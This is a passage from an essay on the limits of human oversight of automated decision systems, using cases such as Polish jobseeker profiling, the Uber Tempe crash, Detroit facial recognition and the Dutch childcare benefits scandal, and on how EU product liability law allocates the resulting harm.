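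The clerks had other reasons to accept the result. AlgorithmWatch reports that most lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and that they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the system recorded each change and clerks had to justify it, but they could accept the proposed profile without justification. Omeljančiuk and colleagues want hospitals to avoid this kind of one-sided burden.

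The low override rate understates how often clerks intervened, because some changed the answers they entered so that the software would propose the profile they thought right, and the statistics counted these cases as agreement. In some offices the computer effectively decided, while in others clerks treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. In *How Context Matters*, Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) attributes such differences to policy, organisation, professional practice and technology. She argues that research on oversight has concentrated on the limits of human thinking and has not examined these conditions systematically.

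Suppose clerks change 40 of 1,000 profiles. If the software was wrong in exactly those 40 cases, the clerks corrected every error. If it was wrong in 400 cases, including those 40, they corrected a tenth of the errors. If it was always right, they made 40 decisions worse. The override rate is 4 per cent in all three scenarios. To find out which is true, the agency would have to take a random sample of changed and unchanged cases and have someone reassess them without seeing the proposed profile. This would have been difficult in Poland, because the law required help "appropriate" to a person's needs and nobody had defined a correct profile.

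The clerks' overrides did not stop the system. The Supreme Audit Office found that it was ineffective and could lead to discrimination. It scored women differently from men and was more likely to put single mothers, disabled people and rural residents in the third profile. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted it changed. The Constitutional Court ruled against the system in 2018 on the narrower ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it could use. The government then decided to abolish the system.

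### What British organisations report

The draft impact assessment in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations in Britain that use AI. In the survey, 84 per cent said they checked AI outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking, and 2 per cent reported no oversight. These organisations were describing their own practice, and many of their systems make no decisions about people. The figures also don't show whether the checks were effective, since the Polish ministry could truthfully have said that a clerk checked every profile.

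The ICO also cites a Bank of England survey in which 55 per cent of the AI applications at financial firms involved automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent of such uses were fully autonomous. The number of decisions that need legal safeguards depends on whether people play a meaningful part in the rest, which neither survey measured. The ICO infers from the human involvement in many systems that true automated decision-making is uncommon. That is plausible only if the people involved have real influence, and many of the recruiters the ICO interviewed were mistaken about this.

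### Five failures

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he did not commit, because facial recognition software had matched his photograph to an image from a shop's camera. The officers had time to look for other evidence, and Green describes the match as clearly incorrect. It was foreseeable that officers would rely on bad matches. The police chief said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, so officers would have to reject 24 wrong matches for every correct one. He still blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. The three companies behind the system also blamed the police. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they introduced a poorly tested system, known to be less accurate on Black faces, in a city with a largely Black population. In 2024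 the city settled with Williams for $300,000 and agreed that police would no longer arrest people based solely on a match.

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road in the dark. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, and that Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. The software warned the operator only about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator was looking at her phone. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid her or brake, despite the late warning.

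The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It could have foreseen that an operator alone in a self-driving car would stop paying attention, and it had cameras that could have shown this. Prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis for charging the company. They charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

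The crew of a US Patriot missile battery had much less opportunity to judge correctly. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men on board. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at radars, and the crew received no signal identifying it as friendly. They had about a minute to decide and lacked the communications link that would have shown them more of the airspace. They could have held their fire, and the system might then have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed, but they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

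The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, wrote in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that future batteries needed more operator involvement. It added that identification of friendly aircraft had already gone poorly in many exercises, so the danger was foreseeable. Both bodies attributed the deaths mainly to equipment, training and procedures, and neither published report singled out one operator for blame.

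Better oversight of the software alone would not have been enough to prevent the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, though careful officials could have spared many families. The tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay years of benefits, sometimes because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it also used a risk model to choose applications for closer checks, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials who reviewed high-risk applications received no explanation of the score. They could ask parents for documents, but they couldn't tell whether the model had selected a family for a good reason. Even a correctly selected family could be ruined, because the authority and the courts read the law as requiring full repayment for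 minor errors.

One of the tax authority's own lawyers warned it in 2017 that it was treating parents unlawfully. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that the tax authority had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also criticised ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for discriminatory and unlawful data processing, and prosecutors declined to bring criminal charges. The state has paid compensation, starting at €30,000 for each parent it recognises as a victim.

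The evidence about Israel's targeting software in Gaza is weaker, because it comes from journalists and the army's reply, and no public inquiry appears to have tested either account. Prompt Media (2026) says the systems, Lavender and The Gospel, help identify targets and warns against confusing them with autonomous weapons. In April 2024 the magazine *+972*, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases.

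The Israeli army replied that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal criteria. The two accounts therefore disagree mainly about what the human reviewer did. If the officers are right, 20 seconds was enough to check a target's sex but not whether he belonged to an armed group, and the army could have foreseen that officers under pressure to approve targets would do no more. If the army is right, someone examined other intelligence before each strike, and records of those examinations could confirm it. Nobody appears to have answered publicly for errors in the software's use.

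### The nearest person to blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame for an automated system's failure can fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver; in her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, who didn't realise that a valve had stuck open, but the light on their control panel indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it.

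The idea fits the Detroit case fairly well, because the department disciplined two officers while the people who had chosen the software criticised them on television. It fits the Tempe case only in part. Vasquez could have stopped the car and was at fault, but Uber had put her in a job that people do badly and then removed the colleague who might have noticed. In the Dutch case the blame fell first on the parents, who had even less control over the system than the officials did.

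Humanwashing, or advertising a human role without disclosing how little it may achieve, can help create a moral crumple zone. Wilson and colleagues offer no case study, but an example from Green would qualify. Austria's employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm for sorting jobseekers, then, when critics objected, described its output as a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. An agency that does this can take credit when the algorithm works and blame an employee when it doesn't.

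The Polish clerks who altered their entries affected decisions in a way that the override rate would not have shown. Wilson and colleagues are therefore too quick to suggest that a human with no evident effect on decisions is probably there for appearance. It would be fairer to expect whoever advertises the human role to provide evidence that it has an effect. Wilson and colleagues want to collect such evidence themselves, by surveying people who work with AI about how often they override it and by observing them at work.

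Naming someone as responsible still helps, despite both criticisms. Someone who knows she will have to explain a decision has a reason to refuse to sign it, or to tell her managers that she can't do the job properly. A victim also has someone to question, which Baum and colleagues value even where nobody is at fault. If a company makes everyone jointly responsible, each employee can assume that somebody else has checked.

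The reply is strongest when the named person has power over the system. The NTSB noted that Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager. Such a manager could have objected when the company removed the second operator from its cars, whereas Vasquez could only accept the change or leave. In the hypothetical X-ray example, the hospital would do better to name the head of radiology, who can allow more time per image or have the sorting switched off.

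### Who pays for the remaining harm

Assigning blame for a wrong decision or explaining it does not compensate the victim. The ICO observes that when automated decisions go wrong, the delays, stress and unfair outcomes often fall on individuals rather than on the organisation that uses the system. If the organisation had to pay for the errors, it would have a stronger reason to find out whether its overseers catch them.

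The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers products that reach the market after that date. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect even if it wasn't careless, but an injured patient still has to prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

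That could be hard with software nobody can easily inspect. The directive therefore lets courts order a company to disclose evidence. It also creates rebuttable presumptions of defect and causation, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* summarises, including one for cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A court also presumes a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies to medical devices in August 2028, a patient could probably argue that an interface that made oversight impossible breached such a requirement.

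A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers, among other things, how people could reasonably be expected to use the product. According to a recital, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as misuse caused by a machine operator's lack of concentration. Automation bias fits this description well. Under the same recital, a warning can't cure a defect, so if radiologists predictably stop reading unmarked images, the company can't defend itself merely by pointing to the instruction to read them all. It would be harder to hold the company liable if a hospital manager ordered staff to discharge everyone with an unmarked image, because a court might call that misuse unreasonable even if the company could have predicted it.

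The overseer's mistake doesn't reduce what the company owes the patient. Suppose a court finds that the software was defective, the radiologist was also negligent, and the patient's loss is €200,000. The patient can claim the whole amount from the company, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital under national law. This limits how far the company can shift blame to the radiologist, at least in the patient's own claim. The company could still argue that the software was not defective and that the radiologist's carelessness was the only cause.

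The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss on its own. A Polish jobseeker assigned the wrong profile would have no claim under it, nor would a Dutch parent who had lost money but suffered no recognised illness. Manufacturers and others in the supply chain can be liable under the directive, but an organisation that uses a system can be liable only if it substantially modifies that system. People harmed by a deployer's carelessness have to rely on national law.

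In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume a link between someone's fault and the system's output. The Commission announced on 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and no successor has appeared. The proposal left a serious gap by excluding harm from a human decision where the AI had only provided information or advice. Its drafters saw no need to cover such harm because the victim could trace it to a person. A refused borrower would therefore have gained nothing from the directive if a loan officer had signed the refusal after reading the software's advice. Wilson and colleagues argue that the exclusion gave companies an incentive to describe a system as having a human in the loop without saying what the human did.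 The withdrawal removes that incentive, but it also removes the help the directive would have given people harmed by a system with no human decision in between.

Some harms leave nobody liable. If the X-ray software is as safe as patients are entitled to expect, and a rested radiologist with enough time overlooks a nearly invisible collapsed lung, the product isn't defective and the hospital hasn't been negligent. The patient then depends on health insurance, social security, or a no-fault compensation scheme if the country has one.
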